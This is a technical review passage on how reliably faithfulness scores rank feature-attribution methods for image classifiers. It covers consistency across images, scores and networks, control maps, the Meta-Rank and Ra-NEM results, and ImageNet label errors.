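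The scores agreed poorly. Removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the average ranking of the methods, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps did well because they give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. They also note that gradient times input and DeepSHAP produce negative scores, so the test began with the pixels that supposedly counted against the class. Removing those pixels should raise the probability of the class, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random.

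Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration that scores can be unreliable, not as a general finding. But they also conclude that average scores don't reliably predict how faithful the methods will be on future images. That is true of a single new image, but the average over a large new set is much more predictable.

### Average rankings and single photographs

Suppose that one method beats another by 0.02 on average over 1,000 photographs, and that the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.15 from one photograph to the next. The standard error of the average difference is

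0.15 / √1,000 = 0.0047

The lead is more than four standard errors, so the same method would almost certainly come first on another 1,000 photographs of the same kind. For a single photograph, however, the chance that it wins is only

Φ(0.02 / 0.15) = Φ(0.133) ≈ 0.55

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better method wins on about 55% of the photographs, which gives an alpha of about 0.01. An alpha close to zero can therefore go with a perfectly clear difference in the averages.

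A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic for the difference between two methods' scores on the same photograph, which determines the standard error above. The confidence intervals that Murphy and Shrestha reported for 1,000 photographs imply standard deviations of roughly 0.13 on ResNet50 and 0.23 on the transformer for a single method's scores. The difference usually varies less than it would if the two methods' scores were unrelated, because subtracting one score from the other cancels out much of the variation that comes from easy and difficult photographs. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.72, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15. With no correlation, it would be 0.28.

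The same reasoning applies to longer lists of methods. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average over N examiners:

R = N · α / (1 + (N − 1) · α)

The lowest alpha in the top row of the CIFAR-10 table is 0.13. At that value, averaging over 100 images gives a reliability of 0.94 and averaging over 1,000 gives 0.99, though methods with almost equal scores could still change order in the ranking.

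The figure of 55% assumes a normal distribution, and the true share could be very different. A method that wins by 0.30 on 20% of the photographs and loses by 0.05 on the other 80% again has an average lead of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.14. It would help if researchers reported the share of photographs on which each method wins as well as the average.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compares two closely related methods image by image. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, and DeepSHAP averages the result over several reference images, which takes much longer. On most measures, DeepSHAP scored better on between 60% and 80% of the ImageNet photographs. Someone who chose DeepSHAP to explain a single prediction would therefore still get the lower-scoring map fairly often. A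 precise average score also does not establish whether either map is faithful.

### Alpha on ImageNet photographs

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet18 and 256 photographs it classified correctly. Most scores had fairly low alphas, and insertion was among the least consistent on nearly every dataset. Their settings may partly explain this. They removed at most 15% of the pixels in the deletion test, and if they also restored at most 15% in the insertion test, the classifier saw mostly blank images.

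The highest alphas came from a test with a partly known answer. The test adds an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the prediction, and measures how much the highest-scoring pixels overlap it. Gevaert and colleagues also raised the alpha of Sensitivity-n on photographs by removing random sets of connected segments instead of pixels. Sensitivity-n uses only 100 random sets, which is a tiny sample of the possible combinations of 50,176 pixels but a much better sample of the combinations of segments, because there are far fewer segments than pixels.

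Fresz, Loercher and Huber's *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reports higher alphas, but for localization scores rather than deletion or insertion. The test resembles the grid pointing game, but each of the 10,000 ImageNet mosaics has two photographs from the target class, and a good map should also give negative scores to the other two photographs. The table shows alpha for four methods that produce both positive and negative scores: B-cos, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP.

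| Score | What it measures | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of the attribution on target photographs that is positive | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| F1 | combination of precision and sensitivity | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | share of all attribution that has the expected sign | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Precision | share of the positive attribution that falls on target photographs | 0.61 | 0.52 |
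| Specificity | share of the attribution on other photographs that is negative | 0.49 | 0.67 |

For precision, they also tested eight methods together and found alphas of 0.71 on ResNet50 and 0.56 on VGG11. They conclude that the scores are reliable in most cases and can help people choose a method.

Another of their experiments shows why a high alpha is not enough. They made mosaics from two very similar-looking breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss mountain dog, and expected the classifiers to have trouble telling them apart. On ResNet50, the alpha for precision fell to 0.24, but the alpha for sensitivity rose to 0.98. Sensitivity ranked the methods almost identically on every mosaic, even though there was little difference between the breeds for the maps to show.

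The ranking is probably consistent because some methods consistently produce more negative scores than others. B-cos, a type of network that generates its own maps, produces hardly any, so it gets a high sensitivity wherever it places its positive scores. The consistent ranking therefore reflects this difference between methods rather than how well their maps match what the classifier used.

Fresz and colleagues also found that different methods had trouble with different images. On mosaics of cats and sports cars, which should be easy to tell apart, most correlations between the methods' precision on ResNet50 were close to zero, and the highest was 0.54. This contrasts with the pixel-flipping results on CIFAR-10. The methods' removal scores share a component because the classifier's confidence falls quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed, while precision in a mosaic depends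 only on where the scores fall in the map.

### Training the classifier to raise alpha

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to make the rankings more consistent by changing how the classifier is trained. They used five datasets, of birds, cars, aircraft, bowel images and human embryos, but not ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained versions of ResNet50 with one or more of three changes:

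- adding photographs with masked or blurred regions, like those in the faithfulness tests
- adding adversarial images
- using focal loss, a training objective that discourages overconfidence

They then compared 12 attribution methods using eight scores and 100 to 200 images per dataset. All three changes together raised alpha by an average of 0.083, while adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.013. The effect varied greatly between scores. On the car photographs, altered images and focal loss raised alpha from 0.071 to 0.360 for a score based on fading out the highest-scoring regions, but lowered it from 0.527 to 0.419 for one based on revealing single patches of a blurred photograph.

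Raising alpha did not always reduce the number of images needed to identify the best method. Gomez and Mouchère estimated the smallest share of the images that would keep the same method in first place with 95% probability. For relatives of Grad-CAM, altered images and focal loss raised alpha by only 0.016 but cut the required share from 47% to 29%. For methods that hide parts of the image, the same changes raised alpha by 0.111, but the required share rose from 70% to 76%.

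Another problem, shared with ROAR, is that the new maps explain a different classifier. On the bird photographs, all three changes together lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 70.0%. Someone who can still choose a classifier may accept this, but the changes do not make the test more reliable for ResNet50 as downloaded from a software library.

### Agreement between scores

*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) compared eight methods on part of the ImageNet validation set, using ResNet50 and VGG16. Different versions of the same score agreed well. When the fill was changed, or small squares were removed instead of single pixels, the correlations between versions ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion and from 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion.

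Insertion and deletion, however, were negatively correlated, at between −0.64 and −0.72 depending on the attribution method. Vandersmissen and Oramas say they first aligned the scores so that a positive correlation would mean agreement. (One sentence in their paper reads as if high insertion scores went with low deletion scores, which would be agreement, but their conclusions require the opposite.) They conclude that the two scores use opposite criteria for a good map.

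This conclusion is doubtful because they calculated each correlation across photographs, for one attribution method at a time. It can be negative even if both scores rank the methods in the same order. Here is an invented example:

| | Insertion, photograph 1 | Deletion, photograph 1 | Insertion, photograph 2 | Deletion, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
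| Method B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Method A has better insertion and deletion scores on both photographs. But each method scores better on insertion for photograph 1 and on deletion for photograph 2, because the classifier's prediction lasts longer on photograph 1.

The choice of target class probably made this effect stronger. Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the labelled class even when the classifier predicted something else, and ResNet50 classified only 75.6% of the photographs correctly. When the labelled class's probability starts near zero, almost any map gets a good deletion score, as in the beagle example, but a poor insertion score.

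Their average results are more useful for judging whether different scores rank the methods similarly. The table includes adaSISE, a method related to RISE that uses the network's internal features as masks, and TAME, which trains a small extra network to produce the map.

| Method | ROAD (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| adaSISE | 0.166 | 47.1% | 92.8% |
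| RISE | 0.170 | 14.0% | 91.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.199 | 66.3% | 80.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 15.0% | 86.3% |
| TAME | 0.206 | 27.5% | 83.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.238 | 94.8% | 83.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 96.9% | 81.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.447 | 97.0% | 89.5% |

The ROAD and average drop rankings of the methods have a Spearman correlation of 0.74, and the same three methods come last in both. Across photographs, the correlation between the two scores was at most 0.41 for any method and slightly negative for one. Two scores can therefore rank methods similarly even when they rank the maps for individual photographs differently. The pointing game, which tests plausibility, has a correlation of only 0.38 with ROAD.

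Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from how scattered the maps are. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the SmoothGrad maps, the ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185, which moved the method from last place to third. Average drop fell from 97% to 49%. Insertion also improved, while deletion became slightly worse and the pointing game score hardly changed. Multiplying a photograph by a map with a few bright dots leaves it almost black, so scattered maps score poorly on average drop even when the dots are in the right places.

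Gevaert and colleagues also found strong negative correlations, between scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and scores from removing the least relevant first. They concluded that the two orders are largely redundant, and that researchers could save time by using only one. By their definitions, a good map scores low in one order and high in the other, so a negative correlation indicates agreement in their study but disagreement in the other study, if both groups followed their own definitions.

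Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most other pairs of scores, and the choice of score could also change which method ranked higher. In one ImageNet comparison, Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP on most scores but clearly worse on two: the deletion of whole segments, and the number of pixels that had to be removed before the prediction changed.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues averaged 14 scores over 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation photographs, using ResNet50 and VGG16. They looked for pairs of scores that ranked nine methods and three control maps almost identically, with a Kendall's tau threshold of 0.9, which means that two scores agree on the order of about 95% of the pairs of methods. Among scores of the same type, they report two such pairs, one measuring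 how concentrated a map is and the other how much it changes when the photograph changes slightly. Neither pair measures faithfulness, so switching from one faithfulness score to another can be expected to change at least part of the ranking.

### Control maps

Agreement between images or scores cannot rule out a shared mistake. Control maps, which a sound faithfulness score should rank low, can reveal one.

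Tomsett and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new score look for ways to trick it. The edge detector in the CIFAR-10 experiment tricked one by ranking among the best entries when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

Poppi and colleagues did this with Fake-CAM, their almost uniform map. They write that it beat the real methods on increase in confidence for all six networks, but their figures show two exceptions. On ResNet101, confidence increased on 44.0% of the photographs with Fake-CAM and on 47.9% with Score-CAM. On ResNeXt101, two real methods did better than Fake-CAM. These exceptions do little to support the score, since a map with no information still came close to the best real method.

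Fake-CAM ranked last on deletion for all six networks and last on insertion for all but VGG16, where it beat three of the five real methods. It also scored perfectly on coherency, the part of the combined metric that measures how closely a map stays the same on the faded photograph.

However, deletion does not detect every useless map. The random map that Nieradzik and colleagues tested scored better on deletion than several real methods. Deletion may detect Fake-CAM but not the random map because the two maps remove pixels in different patterns. If the software removes Fake-CAM's tied pixels row by row, the rest of the photograph stays intact for a long time, whereas a random map scatters holes everywhere. Testing a score with one control therefore can't reveal all its weaknesses.

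Stassin and colleagues used three controls: a random map, an edge detector and a bright blob in the centre. Only the blob is smooth, so it can help show whether a score simply favours smooth maps.

As a control, Gevaert and colleagues tested whether each method did better than a random map by more than chance would explain. On small greyscale images, such as handwritten digits, most methods did on nearly every score. On ImageNet, the results depended more on the score. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps, did better on some scores, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, which produce fine-grained maps, did better on others.

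The localization scores also have a loophole. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single positive pixel on a target photograph would get a perfect score but tell the user almost nothing. Such a map is not strictly a control, because making it requires knowing where the target is, but one could make it from the labels alone, without running the classifier.

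## Whether a ranking on one classifier holds on another

An attribution method can rank first on one classifier because it is good in general or because it happens to suit that network. Researchers test the methods on a second classifier to tell which reason applies, and how much this helps depends on how different the two networks are.

### What a second classifier adds

If nine methods were equally good and only chance decided their order, the method that came first on one classifier would also come first on a second one time in nine, so a repeated win is modest evidence. It is stronger evidence when the whole order repeats, as it did for the four methods in the RISE paper on ResNet50 and VGG16, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

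Two similar networks may give the same ranking by chance, or because they share some peculiarity. Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, transformers that differ mainly in patch size. If a method wins on ViT-B/16, it may suit most classifiers or only transformers of this design. Either way, it would probably win on ViT-B/32 too, so a second win there hardly helps to decide between the two explanations. On ResNet50, the method might have an 80% chance of winning if it suits most classifiers, but only a one in nine chance if it suits only these transformers. A win on ResNet50 would then favour the more general explanation by a factor of about seven.

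Getting the same ranking on two very different classifiers can show that the ranking is reliable, but not that it is valid, because a test could favour smooth maps on every network whether or not they are faithful.

### The Meta-Rank study

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings across many more settings. It tested eight attribution methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backprop, deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. It used six convolutional networks and left out transformers because most attribution methods were designed for convolutional networks.

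Each test case combines a dataset, a network trained on it and a removal order, either most or least relevant first. The study has 26 cases, not the 48 that every possible combination would give:

| Dataset | Content | Networks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45 | remote-sensing images, 45 classes | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B2, DenseNet-121 | 10 |
| Food-101 | dishes, 101 classes | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 | 6 |
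| ImageNet | objects and animals, 1,000 classes | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 | 6 |
| Places-365 | scenes, 365 classes | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 4 |

In each case, Duan and colleagues removed pixels in the order given by each method's maps and tracked the network's accuracy. They ranked the methods by the area under the accuracy curve and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. They called a correlation strong above 0.8, moderate between 0.6 and 0.8, and weak below 0.6. These comparisons cover the three networks they tested on all of the first three datasets.

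| What changes between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The removal order | 9 | 0 |

The only two strong correlations between networks were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one for each order of removing pixels. None of the six comparisons on ImageNet reached a correlation of 0.8. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, layer-wise relevance propagation was the worst of the eight methods on the ImageNet version of Inception-v4, but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

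Training the same architecture on a different dataset gives it different weights, which makes it a different classifier. Guided Backprop did very well on the VGG-19 trained on ImageNet but ranked third from last on the one trained on Food-101. The gap between two and five strong correlations out of 18 is too small to show whether the architecture or the training data matters more.

Rankings changed little during training. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the remote-sensing images and ranked the methods on each version. The final ranking was almost the same as those at 100 and 150 passes, and only slightly less similar to the one at 50. This suggests that the disagreement between architectures is not just random noise in the test. However, a near-copy adds little as a second classifier. A ResNet-18 trained from a different random start would have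 been more informative, because versions from a single training run may have learned largely the same features.

### How much eight methods can show

With eight methods, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σ_i d_i² / 84

where d_i is the difference between method i's ranks in the two lists. A single method can therefore have a large effect. If one method drops from first to fifth and the four below it each move up one place, the sum is 16 + 4 = 20 and the correlation is 0.76. The other seven methods are still in the same order relative to each other, yet this comparison would not count as strong.

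The result is even less certain to hold for other attribution methods. If we treat the eight methods as a random sample from a larger collection, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.94. Counting how many correlations exceed 0.8 also treats 0.79 the same as 0.10. Finding only 2 of 18 above 0.8 therefore shows that close agreement is rare, but not that the rankings are unrelated. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would have a correlation above 0.8 only about 1% of the time.

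In the charts for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, accuracy stays below about 30% of its original value throughout the plotted range, even when the least relevant pixels are removed first. Much of the ranking therefore depends on how a network behaves after it has failed on most images, and different architectures could easily fail in different ways.

Duan and colleagues checked whether ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, gives more consistent rankings. Their four randomly chosen cases were ResNet-18 on remote-sensing images and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each with both removal orders. None of the correlations was strong. But the check includes no ImageNet classifier, and comparing the two networks also means comparing two datasets. The result is also consistent with ROAD's better results on CIFAR-10, because the correlation of 0.58 between the two removal orders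 there would still count as weak in this check.

### Merging rankings that disagree

Duan and colleagues respond to the disagreement by merging all 26 rankings into one, which they call Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods p and q, they calculate P, the share of cases in which p beats q, and convert it to log odds:

logit = log( P / (1 − P) )

If method p wins 20 of the 26 cases against method q, the odds are 20 to 6 and the logit is 1.20. The next step is to find one score κ per method such that κ_p − κ_q equals the logit for every pair. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and the resulting 28 equations in eight unknown scores usually cannot all hold exactly. The published scores sum to zero, as they would in a least-squares solution where each method's score is the sum of its seven logits divided by eight.

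| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Plain gradients | −0.05 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.22 |
| Guided Backprop | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The top two methods are nearly tied. Their scores differ by 0.25, which corresponds to gradient times input beating Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases.

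The score for deconvolution is partly arbitrary. If the scores are a least-squares solution with natural logarithms, its average logit against the other methods is −4.54. But a method that wins one of 26 cases against an opponent has a logit of −3.22, so deconvolution must have lost all 26 cases to at least one opponent. The logit for that pairing is minus infinity, and the software must have replaced it with a finite number that the formulas do not specify.

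A merged ranking predicts which method would probably do better on a new case drawn from the same mix, so it could help someone who has to choose a default method and cannot run any tests. But this mix has ten cases with remote-sensing images and only six with ImageNet. Someone explaining a particular network also needs the ranking for that network. If one method does better on every ResNet and another on every VGG, the merged ranking may be a tie, even though the right choice is clear for each family.

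Duan and colleagues also hope that a wide range of cases will cancel out the bias from removing pixels. This would work only if the bias favoured different methods in different cases. The top three methods all multiply a gradient, or something like it, by the pixel's value or its difference from a reference. Picard and colleagues showed that, for linear classifiers, ranking pixels by weight times value gives the best possible deletion score when removed pixels are set to zero. If Duan and colleagues also set removed pixels to zero, part of the top methods' lead could come from their similarity to the test. Merging the results would not remove this effect, because the similarity is present in all 26 cases.

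### Confidence and raw scores

Meta-Rank compares ranks, which is less risky than comparing the raw scores of different classifiers. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) showed this in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, which tested nine attribution methods on 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Five were ordinary networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. Five were robust versions of the same architectures, meaning they were trained on images altered to mislead them. The other two were versions of ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and altered images.

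For each pair of ordinary and robust networks, Nourelahi and colleagues used 2,000 validation photographs that both networks classified correctly. They kept only photographs with a single object box covering no more than half the image. The deletion and insertion tests both used a fill of zero and changed 448 pixels per step.

Insertion scores were better for the ordinary networks and deletion scores were better for the robust ones, whichever type of attribution method they used. The probable reason is that robust networks are less confident:

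| Architecture | Mean confidence, ordinary | Mean confidence, robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Suppose the maps for the two ResNet-50 networks are equally good, and on both networks the curve averages 30% of the original probability for deletion and 70% for insertion. The ordinary network then scores 0.27 on deletion and 0.62 on insertion, while the robust network scores 0.17 and 0.39. The robust network's maps look better on deletion and worse on insertion only because its curves are lower.

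The measurements fit this account. Mean confidence and mean deletion score had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 across ten networks and 0.78 for individual images. Over all the maps, insertion and deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86, so maps that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The same effect made the two scores seem to conflict when Vandersmissen and Oramas compared photographs, but here it also occurs between networks.

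Nourelahi and colleagues recommend against using insertion and deletion to compare networks with different confidence levels. Dividing each curve by its starting value would remove the difference in the example above, but it would not correct for one network losing confidence faster than another for reasons unrelated to the map, such as greater sensitivity to black pixels.

Methods can still be compared within one network, since every method's deletion curve starts from the same probability. Averaging raw scores over several networks is less safe, because the gaps between methods are usually wider on a confident network, which gives it more influence on the average. Nourelahi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and RISE were among the three best methods on all four of their measures, averaged over ten networks. Two of those measures were the pointing game and a stricter test of overlap with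 the object's box. These results cover only convolutional networks from 2018 or earlier, and RISE has done much worse on some newer ones.

### Ra-NEM's results by classifier

Ra-NEM has the highest average over the four classifiers that Møller and colleagues tested, but its results vary considerably between them. The table gives insertion minus deletion scores, and ViT stands for vision transformer.

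| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | not tested |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.474 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
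| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.362 |

Ra-NEM comes first on three of the four classifiers and fifth on VGG16, where it trails RISE by 0.137 according to the paper's table, or 0.139 according to its text. If the winner on each classifier were chosen at random, a method named in advance would win on at least three of the four about 0.5% of the time, so Ra-NEM's success is unlikely to be due to chance. It is unsurprising, however, because Møller and colleagues trained a separate version of Ra-NEM for each classifier to do well on this kind of test.

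A different choice of classifiers could have changed the paper's main result. On ResNet50 and VGG16, the pair used in the 2018 RISE paper, RISE has the highest average at 0.550, compared with 0.501 for Ra-NEM. On ConvNeXt and the transformer, Ra-NEM averages 0.487 and RISE 0.295. RISE's average is 0.195 higher than that of Integrated Gradients on the older pair, but 0.100 lower on the newer one.

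The eight methods tested on all four classifiers allow a comparison of the full rankings:

| Classifiers compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt and ViT | 0.67 |
| ResNet50 and VGG16 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 and ViT | 0.31 |
| VGG16 and ConvNeXt | 0.00 |
| VGG16 and ViT | −0.17 |

With only eight methods, all these figures are very uncertain, and near-ties explain some of the changes in rank. On ResNet50, for example, the last three methods score within 0.008 of each other. But RISE drops from first on VGG16 to sixth on both ConvNeXt and the transformer, with large gaps between the scores.

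ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but the ranking of attribution methods on it is closest to the transformer's and unrelated to VGG16's. Choosing one convolutional network and one transformer therefore does not guarantee two very different classifiers. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because ConvNeXt and the transformer both process images as patches, and because methods with smooth maps, such as RISE, suit the older networks better, but they did not test this explanation.

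Rankings can also agree across dissimilar classifiers. In Murphy and Shrestha's table, the rankings of eight gradient-based methods on ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 have a correlation of 0.93 when the sign is ignored and 0.79 when only supporting pixels count. Murphy and Shrestha compared methods that were more alike than those of Møller and colleagues. They also tracked the logit and used a blurred fill for both halves of the test. Either difference might explain the closer agreement. Using only gradient-based methods does not ensure agreement by itself, since the eight methods in Meta-Rank all send a signal back through the network and still changed order.

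### A benchmark with seven transformers

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the same data, target classes and settings throughout. They conclude that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. But seven of the networks are transformer variants, some with convolutional layers, and only one is purely convolutional, so the results cannot show how much of the difference is specific to that one network.

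Their faithfulness correlation, one of the study's two faithfulness measures, barely separated the methods. Much of the evidence that rankings change between classifiers comes from other measures, such as overlap with the object and stability under small changes to the image. Methods related to Grad-CAM had the best overlap with object boxes on the convolutional network and most transformers, but did poorly on networks with linear attention, which needs less computation to exchange information between patches. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact object outlines instead of boxes, much of the apparent advantage disappeared. They concluded that the box test was too easy to pass.

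They also give structural reasons why a method might work better on some networks. Grad-CAM assumes that the class score depends on an average over a grid of features, as it does in many convolutional networks. The original vision transformer instead collects information in a class token, an extra item processed along with the image patches. Swin, another transformer, restricts the exchange of information to small windows, which can leave window-shaped patterns in gradient maps. Two methods that follow attention through the network could run on only one of the seven transformers, so the set of methods that can be compared also depends on the classifier.

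### An unreliable test or real differences

A ranking may change from one classifier to another because the removal test is unreliable, or because methods are more faithful on some classifiers than on others. Both are probably true to some extent. If the test is unreliable, the rankings on both classifiers are suspect. If the methods' faithfulness depends on the classifier, each ranking could be correct for its own classifier, and it would be a mistake to look for a single best method.

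There is good evidence that the test itself contributes to differences in rankings between classifiers. When Picard and colleagues changed only the fill, the deletion ranking changed on a single network. Two networks that react differently to the same fill could therefore easily produce different rankings. Using the same settings for every network, as Nishankar and colleagues did, does not solve this problem, because the same fill can disturb one network much more than another.

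Nieradzik and colleagues argue that some consistency is reasonable to expect because researchers design attribution methods for general use. Across their 15 combinations of network and dataset, deletion had an average Kendall's tau of 0.236, which means that two rankings agreed on the order of about 62% of the pairs of methods. Their adversarial test reached 0.466, or 73% of pairs, but some of that increase may come from the random map and the edge detector, which always took the last two places. If the calculation included them, tau for the 14 real methods was only about 0.30, or 65% of pairs. In that case, most of the disagreement between classifiers and datasets remained under the adversarial test.

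Some of the differences between classifiers are already present in the maps before any pixels are removed to test them. Nieradzik and colleagues compared maps from different methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found an average correlation of 0.48 on ResNet-50 but only 0.22 on a small ConvNeXt. Because the maps agree less on ConvNeXt, the methods cannot all be as accurate there as on ResNet-50 unless they were already inaccurate on ResNet-50 in similar ways.

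Ra-NEM's result on VGG16 is a clearer case of a method having trouble with one classifier. RISE scores high on VGG16, so maps with much better scores exist, but Ra-NEM didn't find them. NEMt, which uses the same kind of masking network, also did badly on VGG16, so the difficulty may lie in reading VGG16's internal features. Møller and colleagues point out that Ra-NEM predicts its maps without running the classifier on altered copies of each photograph, but this is true for all four classifiers, so it doesn't explain why VGG16 is the exception.

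An experiment that needs fairly little compute would rank the same methods on two classifiers, using several fills on each, and compare the correlations between rankings within and between classifiers. If rankings with different fills had a correlation of 0.9 on each classifier, but rankings from different classifiers had a correlation of only 0.3, the fill could not explain the disagreement. If both correlations were around 0.3, the instability of the test would be enough to explain it. However, a bias could be consistent across fills and still differ between architectures, so high agreement within each classifier would not prove that the methods' faithfulness differs between the classifiers.

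To tell whether a method's drop in ranking on a second classifier comes from the method or the test, researchers need two classifiers for which they know part of the correct attribution. They could add a small mark at a random position in each photograph and train a ResNet50 and a vision transformer to predict a class that depends only on the mark. They could then measure how much of each map's attribution falls on the mark and run the deletion and insertion tests on the same images. If RISE's maps put as much attribution on the mark for both networks, but RISE ranked lower on the deletion and insertion tests for the transformer, the test would be causing the drop. If its maps also put less attribution on the mark for the transformer, RISE would be less faithful on that network. The result would apply most directly to small, local evidence, and the methods might rank differently on a classifier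 that relies on a whole background.

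## Whether ImageNet's own images and labels bias the test

Researchers who change the fill value, the score or the classifier usually keep the same photographs. If those photographs favor certain kinds of map, all these comparisons will share the bias.

### Wrong labels and several objects

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues rechecked the validation labels. They kept the original label wherever a group of classifiers all agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. About 29% of these, or roughly 14% of the whole validation set, showed several objects or an object with two names among the 1,000 classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook". The procedure left 3,163 images without a label.

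Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels with software that compared the labels with a classifier's probabilities. It flagged 5,440 suspicious images, and five online workers judged each one. This check found 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. The count leaves out any errors among the images that the software didn't flag, because nobody checked them. It also includes 597 images whose labels were incomplete rather than wrong, because the images showed both the labelled class and another one.

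The most recent relabelling covers all 50,000 images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to draw a box around every ImageNet object that stands out at first sight. Software suggested boxes and class names, which the annotators could accept, change or ignore.

| What the new annotations show | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
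| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 12%, about twice the earlier error rate. The share of images with several classes, 33.3%, is also higher than the 11% to 22% in four earlier relabellings. Volkov and colleagues attribute this to their original instructions, which asked annotators to label every visible object. The figures may still change slightly because a second round of checks is under way.

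Wrong labels matter mainly when researchers explain the labelled class, because those who explain the predicted class don't use the label. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. If the classifier recognises the bridge, the curves for "pier" will probably stay near zero for any map, as in the beagle example. If two methods score the same on 12% of the photographs, the average gap between them shrinks by 12%, but the same method still leads.

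Labels can also affect which photographs researchers test. If they keep only those where the classifier's answer matches the label, they discard the mislabelled bridge when the classifier recognises it and keep it when the classifier repeats the mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks repeated the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so the filter can keep different mislabelled photographs for different classifiers. The effect may be small in practice, since Nourelahi and colleagues got similar results when they ran their nine methods on correctly classified photographs and on 2,000 random ones.

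Both of their samples excluded photographs with more than one official box, to avoid ambiguous scenes with several objects. But the official boxes mark only the labelled class, so a photograph of one monitor and one keyboard would pass the filter if its label is "monitor", because it has a single box.

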